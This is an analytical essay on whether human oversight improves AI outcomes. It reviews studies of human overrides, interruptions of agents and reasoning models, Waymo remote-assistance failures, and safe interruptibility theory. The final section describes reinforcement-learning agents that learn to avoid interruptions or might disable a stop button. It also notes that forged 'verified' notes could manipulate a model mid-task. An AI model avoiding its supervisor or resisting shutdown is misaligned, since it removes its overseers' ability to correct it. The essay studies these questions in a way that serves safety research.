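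*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) discusses an experiment in which giving people the final say lowered accuracy in one task and raised it in another, compared with the AI alone. When people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, they were right 55% of the time on their own and 69% with AI advice. The AI alone was right 73% of the time, so accuracy was four percentage points lower when people made the final decision. In a task with the same design, people classifying pictures of birds were right 81% of the time on their own and 90% with advice, compared with 73% for the AI alone.

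Vaccaro and colleagues combined 106 such experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023. They measured effects with Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in standard deviations. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

The figure of −0.23 compares the combination with whichever performed better alone, which in some experiments was the person, so it does not measure the effect of human overrides. The combination did worse than the AI alone when the AI was the better performer (g = −0.54), but better than either alone when the person was (g = 0.46). The person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it. This fits the hotel and bird results, although the experiments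 did not isolate this ability.

In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their earlier review for generative AI, using AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers, almost none of which were in the first review. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). The second result comes from only 171 of the 1,955 measured effects, because most experiments did not test the AI by itself. Its confidence interval overlaps the earlier one, so it doesn't show that people have become a greater hindrance. The comparison also slightly disadvantages people working with AI, because picking the better performer after seeing the scores rewards luck as well as ability.

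Results varied enormously between the experiments behind both averages, and the averages measure performance without weighing the harm that different errors would do. They are evidence that a human with the final say often makes a stronger AI less accurate, but they don't show that this happens in any particular oversight arrangement, let alone in nearly all of them, as the strong claim requires.

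More human involvement can also improve results. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026), in *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams*, studied teams that checked whether findings in quantitative social science could be reproduced. Teams did better when people used AI as an assistant than when the AI led the work, but they did not measurably outperform teams without AI.

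### When the AI is misleading

An average over all cases can hide what happens when the AI is badly wrong, which is when oversight is most needed. Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods developed Joint Activity Testing to address this problem. They test people and the AI together on difficult cases where the AI performs well, moderately or badly, and report the results separately for each level of AI performance.

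AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025) describes a test with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant reviewed ten historical intensive-care cases and rated how concerned they were about each patient. They worked without AI, with a predicted risk of an emergency, with AI annotations on the patient's data, or with both. Good performance meant high concern for patients heading for an emergency and low concern for the others.

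When the predictions were most accurate, participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI. When the predictions were most misleading, they did 96% to 120% worse. A loss of 100% on this scale means participants no longer distinguished between emergencies and other patients, and a larger loss means they were more worried about the wrong patients. The annotations were meant to help participants judge the prediction, but had little effect when it was on screen. Rayo said in Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) that the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, "swept everything else away".

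These figures show why Morey, Rayo and Woods distrust averages. Suppose every case were one of the two extremes, with a 60% gain when the AI was right and a 108% loss when it was misleading. If the AI misled people in one case in ten, the average would still be a 43% gain. A hospital that looked only at the average would adopt the tool without knowing that it made nurses misjudge patients they could have assessed correctly alone.

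The experiment compares nurses who had AI with nurses who did not, so it tests whether AI advice helps nurses. Nurses who lose the ability to recognise an emergency when the AI is wrong are ill-equipped to override it, but the published comparison doesn't show how the AI would have performed alone.

Neely (2026), in *A human in the loop is not a control*, describes a randomised study from *npj Digital Medicine* in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with an AI's help. The researchers lowered the AI's reliability in steps from 90% to 60%, 50% and 0%. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only 12.5% mentioned that the system had got worse, and only 37.5% said so when asked directly.

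Neely correctly concludes that the physicians did not reliably override a failing machine, but the first stage points to a different problem. If the AI was right 90% of the time, physicians who accepted every answer would have scored 90%, not 81%. They must have misclassified at least one in ten of the sounds that the AI classified correctly. In the last stage, physicians who accepted every answer would have scored zero, and the physicians in the study scored 58%.

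Human involvement therefore lowered accuracy by about nine percentage points when the AI worked well and raised it by about 58 when the AI failed completely. If those were the only two conditions, the physicians would raise overall accuracy only if the AI were failing completely more than about 13% of the time. Few hospitals would keep a system that failed so often, but a hospital might still want physicians involved to protect against a rare failure with severe enough consequences.

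The study also tested *cognitive forcing*, a popular remedy in which people form their own view before they see the AI's answer. It did not improve performance. In the last stage, the physicians who used it scored 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The study had few participants, so this is better evidence that the remedy is unreliable than that it does harm. Neely also notes that 38% of the physicians were still in training and that the AI's failure was much more abrupt than most real failures. The last stage added deliberate mismatches between what the physicians heard and what they saw, so the AI's lower reliability may not explain all of the fall in accuracy.

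### How readily do people correct an error?

People might correct an AI less readily than they would a colleague. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one student's exercise, a list showing which of its five answers were correct, and a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. The work deserved either 8, which made the suggestion too harsh, or 2, which made it too lenient. The researchers told some teachers that a colleague had suggested the grade and others that an AI had. The teachers then gave their own grades.

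When the suggestion was too harsh, teachers' grades were an average of 1.4 points from the fair grade if they believed the suggestion came from a colleague, and 1.6 points if they believed it came from an AI. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated that the AI label increased this gap by 0.3 points, or 22%. When the suggestion was too lenient, the label made no significant difference.

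Even with the AI label, the teachers on average removed nearly half of the three-point error in the harsh grades. However, the list of correct answers made the fair grade easy to work out, and real grading is usually harder.

All the suggested grades were wrong, so the experiment can measure how well teachers repaired errors but not how often they would have spoiled correct grades. A teacher who ignored every suggestion and followed the list would have got a perfect score. The results show that teachers deferred modestly to harsh AI grades, but not whether their overrides would improve on the grades of an AI that was usually right.

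Warnings raise a similar difficulty. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, 93% of participants who were warned said they had noticed errors in the AI's results, compared with 81.6% of those who were not warned. A warning may help people catch mistakes, but it may also make them suspicious of correct outputs. We need both h and f to know whether warnings lower the error rate.

### Agreeing with the AI or correcting it

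A person with AI advice can match or beat the AI without correcting many of its mistakes. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues compared members of the public with GPT-5-mini, a small language model, on questions about knowledge, facts, long documents and deception. On 952 test questions, the AI was right 68.9% of the time and a majority vote of the people 49.9%.

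The AI was wrong and the people were right on only 8.9% of the questions. Someone who always knew whose answer to use could therefore have answered about 78% correctly. Xu and colleagues' best rule, based on how confident the AI and the people were, reached 69.3%. It missed most of the useful overrides because the AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

Xu and colleagues then looked at 122 questions on which the AI was unusually uncertain. People answered 28.4% correctly on their own and 38.3% when they saw the AI's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. The AI alone answered 37.7% correctly, so people with its help led it by 0.6 percentage points, or less than one question.

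The improvement came mostly from accepting good advice. People's accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the AI had answered correctly, but by only 5.3 points on questions it had got wrong, and the smaller gain was not statistically significant. There is therefore little sign that people's corrections improved on the AI's answers. Routing each question to either the person or the AI did significantly better than the AI alone in an analysis of individual answers, but not in an analysis of majority votes.

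These results might not apply to experts or to stronger models. People may also still be useful for catching particular kinds of error. In tests involving deception and sabotage, people noticed patterns familiar from everyday fraud, while the AI was better at spotting sabotage hidden in routine operations. An overseer who is worse than the AI overall could still correct errors that the AI regularly makes, as long as the overseer intervenes only in those cases.

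### A success in breast screening

The strongest evidence that people and AI can do better together comes from a Swedish trial of breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-supported screening with the standard practice, in which two radiologists read each scan without AI. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of the two methods. AI-supported screening detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard screening.

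The improvement came without a higher false-alarm rate, since both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of women without cancer, according to the clinical reference service epocrates. The signal-detection measure d′ rose from about 2.8 to about 3.0. The AI also reduced the radiologists' workload. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports that cancers appearing between screenings, which can include missed ones, occurred at a rate of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That difference was not statistically significant, but it gives no sign that the lighter workload led to more missed cancers.

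The trial is persuasive because it took place in a real screening programme and followed the women's outcomes. Radiologists with AI did better than radiologists alone. But no group of women had their scans read only by AI, so the trial can't show whether the radiologists improved on the AI's decisions. They may have caught cancers that the AI missed, or dismissed cancers that it had flagged correctly.

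Records from other workplaces, such as the outcomes when hiring managers or judges departed from an algorithm's score, could in principle fill this gap. But people choose which scores to override, and the result of the other decision is often unknown. An employer, for example, doesn't learn how well a rejected applicant would have done the job.

### Why rarer errors make vigilance costlier

A better AI makes fewer errors, but someone who reviews everything still has to check the same number of outputs. Each repaired error therefore takes more checks, on average 1/(e·h·r), where e is the share of outputs that are wrong. With h = 0.6 and r = 0.8, that is about 42 checks when 5% of outputs are wrong, 208 when 1% are wrong and 2,083 when 0.1% are wrong. At two minutes per check, repairing one error takes about 1.4, 7 and 69 hours, respectively.

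People tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, but that calculation assumes the share stays the same. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) studied this prevalence effect on a platform where people label medical images. If an error rate of 1% caused h to fall from 0.6 to 0.3, each repair would take 417 checks instead of 208, and false overrides would have to stay below about 0.24% of correct outputs instead of 0.5%. People also struggle to keep watching when almost nothing happens, as Bainbridge described, which would make this worse.

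An overseer should need stronger evidence to override when errors are rare, so missing a larger share of them isn't always a failure of attention. Suppose an overseer has a d′ of 2.2, repairs 80% of the errors they override and uses the best threshold for when misses and false alarms are equally bad. The table shows the result for 10,000 outputs.

| AI error rate | Share of errors overridden | Errors repaired | Errors created | Net reduction |
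|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 37% | 147 | 53 | 94 |
| 1% | 14% | 11 | 5 | 6 |

When the AI's errors became five times rarer, the benefit of checking its outputs fell about fifteenfold. This overseer never becomes harmful, but eventually prevents too few errors to justify the time, unless a missed error would be very serious. In that case, the overseer should step in more readily and accept more false overrides. *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark* (Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter, 2024) warns against relying on vigilance in health care, where many errors are this serious, and recommends designs that help clinicians stay vigilant.

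The prevalence effect also complicates the tests with planted errors that Mitchell and colleagues proposed and Neely recommends. If 20% of the outputs in the test are wrong but only 1% are wrong in ordinary work, reviewers will probably catch a larger share of the errors in the test. Planted errors also don't measure how often reviewers wrongly change correct outputs.

Checking only the outputs most likely to be wrong can reduce the burden of vigilance. Suppose 1% of outputs are wrong, and a warning flag picks out a tenth of the outputs, including half of the wrong ones. Then 5% of the flagged outputs are wrong. A person who reviews only those has a tenth of the work and can make false overrides at about five times the rate of someone who reviews every output before doing more harm than good. The other half of the errors would go unchecked, and a poor flag would miss more. In Xu and colleagues'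 deception tests, the AI's confidence was no better than chance at indicating which of its answers were wrong.

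## What happens when people interrupt AI agents or guide driverless cars?

Unlike the AI in most experiments on overriding, an AI agent may already have edited files, sent messages or moved data by the time someone interrupts it. Its plan is also based on its original instruction. An interruption can change that instruction without reversing the actions or updating the plan, as happened when Grigorev corrected Claude Code.

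### A job stopped halfway

Suppose an agent is moving an online shop's data to a new database. The data is in five tables (customers, addresses, products, orders and payments), and each takes 20 minutes to move. When the agent finishes a table, it switches the website to the new copy. After three tables, the operator remembers that the new database should store prices in pence, not pounds, and stops the agent.

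The website now saves new customers in the new database but still saves orders in the old one, which rejects orders from customers it has no record of. Suppose 30 orders an hour fail for this reason. The table compares four responses to the interruption with what would have happened without it.

| Course of action | Time until all five tables are together | Further failed orders | What remains to be done |
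|---|---|---|---|
| Never stop the agent | 40 minutes | 20 | Convert all the prices later |
| Leave it stopped overnight | 12 hours | 360 | Everything below, the next morning |
| Resume with the new instruction | 1 hour | 30 | Check that the agent converted every price |
| Undo the three moves | 2 hours | 60 | Start the migration again |
| Finish by hand | 6 hours | 180 | Nothing, if the person understood what the agent had done |

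Resuming takes an hour because the agent still has to move two tables and convert the prices in the products table, which it has already moved. Undoing takes two hours because someone also has to carry over the records of customers who have registered since the move, or those records would be lost.

Resuming loses the fewest orders of the four responses if it goes well. But the agent might apply the new instruction only to the tables it has yet to move. Orders would then be in pence and products in pounds, so the shop would sell a £20 item for 20 pence. Suppose this mistake would spoil 600 orders before anyone noticed, and that a spoiled order is as bad as a failed one. If the agent makes the mistake with probability q, resuming loses 30 + 600q orders on average. Resuming is then worse than undoing if q is above 5%, and worse than finishing by hand if q is above 25%.

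The interruption itself may have been a mistake. An uninterrupted agent would have lost only 20 more orders and left a consistent database, with prices that someone could convert later. But if the agent had been about to delete the payment records, stopping it would have been worthwhile even if it meant losing 360 orders. The old database and the finished new one are both safe, but a half-converted one isn't, so a full stop partway through does harm for as long as it lasts. Saved checkpoints would make the work easier to undo.

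### Changing an agent's instructions

Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *When Users Change Their Mind*, tested how well agents handle changes to their instructions. Their benchmark, InterruptBench, has 165 tasks on working copies of websites, including a map, a shop and a discussion forum. They tested six models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and versions of Qwen3, DeepSeek and Mistral.

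For each task, the researchers first let the agent follow the initial instruction to the end and counted its actions. They then replayed the first 60% of those actions, inserted a message from the user and let the agent continue. The message added a missing requirement, revised a mistaken one or retracted an unnecessary one. An automatic check compared the results of both runs with the final goal.

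In the "addition" condition, the interruption turned a success into a failure in 1 to 5 tasks per model, and a failure into a success in 27 to 70. These counts overstate the benefit of interruption, because the uninterrupted agents were graded on a requirement they never received. In one task, the initial instruction was to compare walking and driving times from downtown Pittsburgh to Carnegie Mellon University. The user then asked for the journey to start from Randyland, elsewhere in the city, so an uninterrupted agent could answer the original question perfectly and still fail.

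The 27 to 70 improvements therefore mostly show that agents do better when they know what the user wants. A fairer test of interruption would compare interrupted agents with agents that had the full instruction from the start. The successes that became failures are better evidence of harm, because in those cases the agent would have reached the goal without the message.

Those failures are few partly because the agents seldom succeeded even without interruption. In the addition condition, uninterrupted agents reached the final goal in only 14 to 22 of 165 tasks, depending on the model. The last column of this table therefore gives the share of those successes that became failures when the agent was interrupted.

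| Change of instruction | Successes turned into failures, per model | Failures turned into successes, per model | Uninterrupted successes lost, all models together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1 to 5 | 27 to 70 | 20 of 105 (19%) |
| Revision | 0 to 2 | 25 to 86 | 5 of 27 (19%) |
| Retraction | 5 to 10 | 21 to 41 | 45 of 203 (22%) |

(Two captions in the paper's appendix swap the labels for the two kinds of change, but the success rates in its main text show which way round they belong.)

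About a fifth of the tasks that succeeded without an interruption failed when the agent was interrupted. The interruptions may not have caused all of these failures, because agents' behaviour is partly random and some runs might have failed from the 60% mark even without a message. Zou and colleagues also designed each task so that the initial instruction should lead to a different answer from the final one, which means many of the uninterrupted successes were probably lucky. Replaying each run several times from the same point, with and without the message, would help distinguish failures caused by the message from those due to chance.

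The Randyland task shows one way an interruption can do harm. A failing agent acknowledged the new starting point but left the old one in the map's "From" field, so it reported travel times for the wrong journey. A successful agent changed the field and recalculated the route before answering. Like the agent that forgets to convert the products table, the failing agent had the new instruction but still used a result from the old one.

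In the four addition tasks where Sonnet succeeded without an interruption but failed with one, it also took an average of about 22 more actions when interrupted. Someone watching might have mistaken these extra actions for progress.

Zou and colleagues also varied when the message arrived. Opus succeeded in 47% of tasks when it came 20% of the way through and in 57% when it came at 80%, so having done more work didn't seem to hurt its performance. They report that weaker models did worse with late interruptions, but the evidence for this is weak because Haiku and DeepSeek have identical scores on every website at three of the four interruption points, which looks like a copying error.

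Control theory suggested that several interventions in quick succession might do more harm than the same number spread out. InterruptBench includes runs with up to three interruptions, but it can't test this idea, because each message supplied another necessary piece of the task. The success rate rose with the number of messages for five of the six models. For DeepSeek, it fell from 21.2% with two messages to 20.6% with three. Zou and colleagues take this as a sign that later updates can interfere with earlier ones, but the difference is one task out of 165.

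### Interrupting a model's reasoning

In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026) studied interruptions that happen before a model acts in the world. Reasoning models write out their working at length before they answer. Wu and colleagues interrupted this working at points from 10% to 90% of its length, on mathematics and programming problems, and either forced the model to answer, told it to hurry, or corrected the problem it was solving.

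The corrections did the most damage. Accuracy fell by up to 60% when they arrived late in the reasoning. Wu and colleagues named three kinds of failure, which describe patterns in the text and not feelings:

- *Reasoning leakage* followed forced answers. The model continued its working inside the answer, which could become ten times as long as usual. In programming tasks, it sometimes continued in the comments of the code.
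- *Panic* followed requests to hurry. The model ended its reasoning almost immediately and gave a wrong answer. Accuracy on hard problems fell by up to 30%.
- *Self-doubt* followed corrections. The model questioned whether the correction was right, or carried on with the original problem.

At the 30% mark, self-doubt accounted for roughly 80% of the errors that followed corrections, though it was rare in OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS. Another model, GPT-5, classified the errors, and its labels matched the researchers' in 88% of a sample of 50.

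Wu and colleagues recovered some of this loss by adding a short note after the correction, written in the model's own voice, stating that it had verified that the correction came from the user. The note eliminated the loss on the two easier sets of mathematics problems but only reduced it on competition mathematics and programming, and Qwen3 remained especially fragile on programming. The note also creates a security risk that these tests did not measure. Some doubt about text that appears in the middle of a task is useful because the text might come from an attacker, and a model that accepts any note saying "verified" would also accept a forged one.

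Forced answers were less of a problem than corrections. Answers were generally better when the interruption came later, so stopping early reduced accuracy but usually didn't eliminate it.

A user who makes a late correction can also discard the model's reasoning and start again with the right problem. This usually takes more computation than continuing, but it avoids mixing old and new assumptions. Restarting is easy if the model has only been reasoning, but an agent that has already moved three tables would have to restart with those tables moved.

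Wu and colleagues mostly used open-weight models, because the companies behind closed ones don't let outsiders edit a model's reasoning midway. Their main tests used Qwen3-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and Magistral Small 1.2, and further tests used other sizes of Qwen3 and GPT-OSS and versions of DeepSeek-R1 and Nemotron. They also tested GPT-5.4-Mini with its internal reasoning switched off, asking it to write its working in its answer. All three failures appeared, but this setup doesn't show how the model behaves when it reasons normally.

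Larger models did not reliably do better. The smallest Qwen3 model handled corrections worst, but GPT-OSS-120B panicked more often than the smaller GPT-OSS-20B (52.8% against 30.7%). Neither study covers the strongest models of late 2026, for which there appear to be no comparable published results. Newer models may incorporate corrections much better, especially if developers have trained them on interrupted tasks.

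There also appear to be no published experiments on interrupting teams of agents. Stopping one member could leave the others waiting for its output or relying on work it never finished, much as the trading halts of August 2015 left dealers unable to value funds. Stopping the whole team would avoid these problems but could leave more actions half-finished.

### How often people interrupt agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports the share of turns in which people interrupted Claude Code. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops. People with about ten sessions of experience interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users about 9%. New users let the agent act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and the most experienced users did so in over 40%.

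Anthropic's explanation is that new users approve actions one at a time and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. As people gain experience, they therefore interrupt agents mid-task more often, so how agents handle interruptions matters more.

People's reasons for interrupting agents only partly match the interruptions studied in experiments. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, similar to InterruptBench's additions and revisions. Another 5% changed the requirements. But 17% occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user wanted to take the next step personally. The experiments provide little evidence about these last two kinds. Claude itself classified the interruptions, and Anthropic could not check the underlying conversations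 by hand for privacy reasons.

These data measure how often people interrupt, not whether interrupting helps. Among Anthropic's staff, human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. The agent probably got better, which would both raise its success rate and give people fewer reasons to step in, so these figures don't show that fewer interventions caused the improvement.

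Anthropic also estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through its public programming interface were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. This is reassuring for short tasks, but if every action had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a task with 100 actions would have a 55% chance of including at least one. The real chance is probably lower, because irreversible actions are likely to cluster in certain kinds of work. Even so, someone who interrupts a long task can't assume they can undo everything the agent has done.

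### Answering a driverless car's questions

Partial intervention works differently in driverless taxis because the car usually requests it. When a Waymo car is unsure how to proceed, it can send a question to remote staff. According to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), they reply with advice about the safest action, and the car typically follows it. They do not steer or brake. Other companies give remote staff varying degrees of control, according to the insurance trade journal Carrier Management (2025).

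This avoids some problems of shared control. The person and the car don't push against each other, and a delayed answer can't turn the wheel at the wrong time. But the car still depends on getting a correct answer in time.

On 12 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car in Austin, Texas, came upon a school bus that had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the empty car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent remote staff a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. A worker in Novi, Michigan, wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt.

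This supports the weak claim, at least for expected harm. The car had already stopped and would probably have kept waiting without an answer. The human agent's wrong answer sent it past a bus that was loading children. The NTSB's account is preliminary and does not give a probable cause, so it isn't yet clear why the agent gave that answer. The case also doesn't show that remotely assisted cars are worse than ordinary drivers, since five other vehicles passed the same stopped bus.

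Most of the known school-bus violations have no such link to remote staff. Waymo's recall filing, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), published by the US road safety regulator NHTSA, describes a software fault that appeared in the autumn of 2025. The software could classify a car stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car would then drive on to get out of the way. Waymo knew of 12 citations linked to this fault and no collisions. It updated all 3,067 affected cars between 5 and 17 November.

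The violations continued. In a letter on file with NHTSA, Austin's school district counted 19 since the start of the school year. Five came after Waymo told the district on 5 November that the updates were in place, although some may have involved cars that had not yet received them. A year later, Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported that NHTSA was examining whether the fix had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after November 2025. NHTSA has not yet determined their causes. According to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026), Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026.

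The person's wrong answer affected one car on one street, but the software fault could recur in any car that met a school bus. According to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), Waymo had 4,488 driverless cars by November 2026. A fault in their shared software could therefore cause more harm than an occasional human mistake, and a person who answers each question separately could prevent some of that harm.

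### When too many cars ask at once

Human help can also fail across a whole fleet if many cars need it at once. On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send requests to remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests created a backlog and the delayed answers added to the congestion.

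Suppose staff can answer ten requests a minute from driverless cars. They can keep up if nine arrive each minute, but if demand rises by a third, to 12, the queue grows by two a minute. After 55 minutes, 110 cars are waiting and a new request takes 11 minutes to answer, even if every answer is correct.

In San Francisco, the first signals failed around noon, and the cars handled them without notable problems for several hours. Waymo (2026) told California's transport regulator that the cars' requests began to far exceed their usual level at about 5 pm. Some cars waited at dark junctions for an answer. Waymo had already been returning some cars to the depot since about 3 pm because its own facilities had lost power. At about 5:55 pm, it suspended its taxi service and sped up its efforts to park or recall the cars.

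Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of needing outside help. In over 96% of these, the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest someone had to retrieve it. Not all of the stops were at dark signals. Waymo also says it can't always be sure that the remote help was necessary without an expert review of each stop, so the 96% doesn't measure how often remote staff succeeded.

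The stops had consequences for other people. SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, reports that at least three Waymo cars directly hindered emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. (It also says that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that figure probably counts stops, since only 829 of the cars were in the area.)

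Stuck cars can also block one another. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote staff treat each car as a separate case. A car waiting for an answer from staff can therefore cause other cars to need answers too. As in the control theory examples, the delay grows as people try to correct more.

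A fleet that treated dark signals as four-way stops without requesting confirmation would have avoided the backlog, and Waymo has moved in this direction. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when its service was smaller. It now marks areas with a power cut so that cars there send requests less often, and an alert warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase.

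These changes suggest that Waymo thinks the cars requested confirmation too often, but they don't prove that human confirmation added risk overall. Whether it did depends on how often staff told a car to wait when it would otherwise have driven into danger, and Waymo has not published that number. If this happened in ten of the thousands of crossings, the checks might have prevented a serious crash, but if it never happened, they caused only delay.

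Suspending the service was also a human intervention, and it probably helped because it took cars off the streets when people could no longer answer individual cars' requests fast enough. An earlier suspension might have prevented more of the congestion, but in the first hours it would have shut down a service that was still working.

### How common are these failures?

Waymo was on course to complete more than 14 million rides in 2025, according to Fortune (2025). Dividing the 19 violations in Austin by that total would give a misleadingly low rate, because most rides never pass a school bus that is loading children. The relevant rate for the software is violations per encounter with such a bus. For remote staff, it is wrong or late answers per question, weighted by the harm those answers could do.

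Waymo has not made those figures easy to calculate. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that the company at first refused to tell the regulator how many cars had stalled in the power cut, citing trade secrets. Waymo released the number of stops three weeks later. At a city hearing in March, its representatives would not give the ratio of remote staff to cars or say how long the disabled cars had blocked traffic, according to SFCTA.

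Like pilots' successful corrections, useful answers from remote staff are less likely to become public. One helpful case is on record because it followed a collision in Santa Monica, where a Waymo car struck a student pedestrian, causing minor injuries. The NTSB reports that a remote agent in Novi called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, where it stayed until the police arrived.

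## Does intervening change how a learning system behaves later?

Interrupting an agent can disrupt its current task. If the agent learns from experience, the interruption becomes part of that experience and can change how the agent behaves later, when nobody is intervening.

Most deployed AI models don't learn while people use them, because their *weights*, the numbers that determine how a model responds to an input, stay fixed after training. But developers may train the next version on records of people's corrections, and an agent with fixed weights may read notes or logs from earlier work. Researchers have run experiments on robots and current language models. They have also proved theorems about simple learners and idealised agents, but these don't automatically apply to language models.

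### A robot that learns to stay indoors

*Reinforcement learning* trains a program by letting it try actions and giving it numerical rewards. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that learns this way. The robot can sort boxes indoors for a reward of 0.6, or go outside and carry boxes in for a reward of 1, because carrying matters more. Half the time it goes outside, it rains, and a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing.

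Suppose that both jobs take equally long and that the robot can't tell in advance whether it will rain. Its average reward for outdoor work is

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5

This is less than 0.6, so the robot learns to stay indoors, even on dry days. If staff later gave it a waterproof cover and stopped interrupting it, outdoor work would earn 1 every time, but a robot that never went outside wouldn't discover this.

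The estimate of 0.5 is accurate in one sense, since half of the trips failed. Orseau and Armstrong still count it as a bias, because the designers chose the rewards to describe the job and the interruptions were not part of it. They worry that the same kind of learning could lead an agent to disable its stop button.

### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong call an agent *safely interruptible* if repeated interruptions don't stop it from learning to act as well as it would if no more were coming. Such an agent neither avoids interruptions nor seeks them.

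Their definition separates the agent's own policy π, its rule for choosing actions, from an interruption policy π_INT, which takes over when someone presses the button. In situation s, the agent follows the mixture

θ·I(s)·π_INT + (1 − θ·I(s))·π

Here I(s) is 1 if someone has pressed the button and 0 if not, and θ is the probability that the press takes effect. The agent is safely interruptible if θ can rise to 1 over time while

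V(π*) − V(π) → 0

where V is the expected future reward and π* is the best policy without interruptions. Both values start from the situations that the interrupted agent actually reaches.

Treating an interruption as a forced change of policy solves part of the problem. Any learner that averages rewards will undervalue carrying if the robot's data record "carried a box, earned 0", but its estimate for carrying stays at 1 if they record "stopped, earned 0" instead.

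The rest depends on how the learner values actions that pay off later. Going outside earns nothing in itself, but it lets the robot carry a box at the next step. Two standard algorithms, Q-learning and Sarsa, estimate its value differently:

- Q-learning uses r + γ × (value of the *best* next action).
- Sarsa uses r + γ × (value of the next action the agent *actually takes*).

The immediate reward is r, and γ discounts later rewards. With γ = 0.9, and ignoring everything after the trip, Q-learning's estimate for going outside is 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, whether or not someone stops the robot. Sarsa's updates use 0.9 on dry trips and 0 on rainy ones, so its estimate settles at about 0.45. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and Sarsa is not. They fix Sarsa by using the next action the agent's own policy would have chosen, even if a person forced a different one. In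 the example, this restores the estimate to 0.9.

An agent that plans as if it won't be interrupted can earn less reward. In another of their examples, the policy that is best without interruptions is worth 2 if never interrupted, but less than 1.75 if interruptions take effect at least half the time. A policy that avoids the place where interruptions happen is worth 1.8. An agent that maximises the reward it will actually receive therefore avoids its supervisor, while a safely interruptible agent follows the first policy despite the lower reward.

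The proof for Q-learning relies on strong assumptions. The agent must face a finite number of situations and be able to get from any of them to any other, which rules out irreversible mistakes such as deleting the only copy of a database. It must also try every action in every situation infinitely often. Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the designers have specified the right rewards. Their guarantee holds only as training time goes to infinity, so it puts no bound on how badly the agent behaves in its first month.

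The agent must also sometimes ignore the button, or constant interruptions could prevent it from exploring. One proposed schedule sets the probability that a button press works to θ = 1 − c/log(t) after t steps, where c is at most 1. With c = 1, about 7% of presses would still have no effect after a million steps. A smaller c would lower that share, but a real emergency stop should work every time.

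Orseau and Armstrong extended the result to an idealised agent that learns to act well in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate, although nobody could build that agent. They left open whether methods that adjust a policy directly can be safely interruptible. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments, classifies policy-gradient methods, which are one such family, as not safely interruptible without modification. Developers train many language models with policy-gradient methods, so the theorem about Q-learning gives little reason to think those models are safely interruptible.

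Engineers may also want an agent to learn about interruptions. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) trains drone-navigation agents with random temporary overrides, which become more frequent as training goes on. The agents receive information about each override so they can learn to handle the takeover and handback. A mask restricts what the training update uses.

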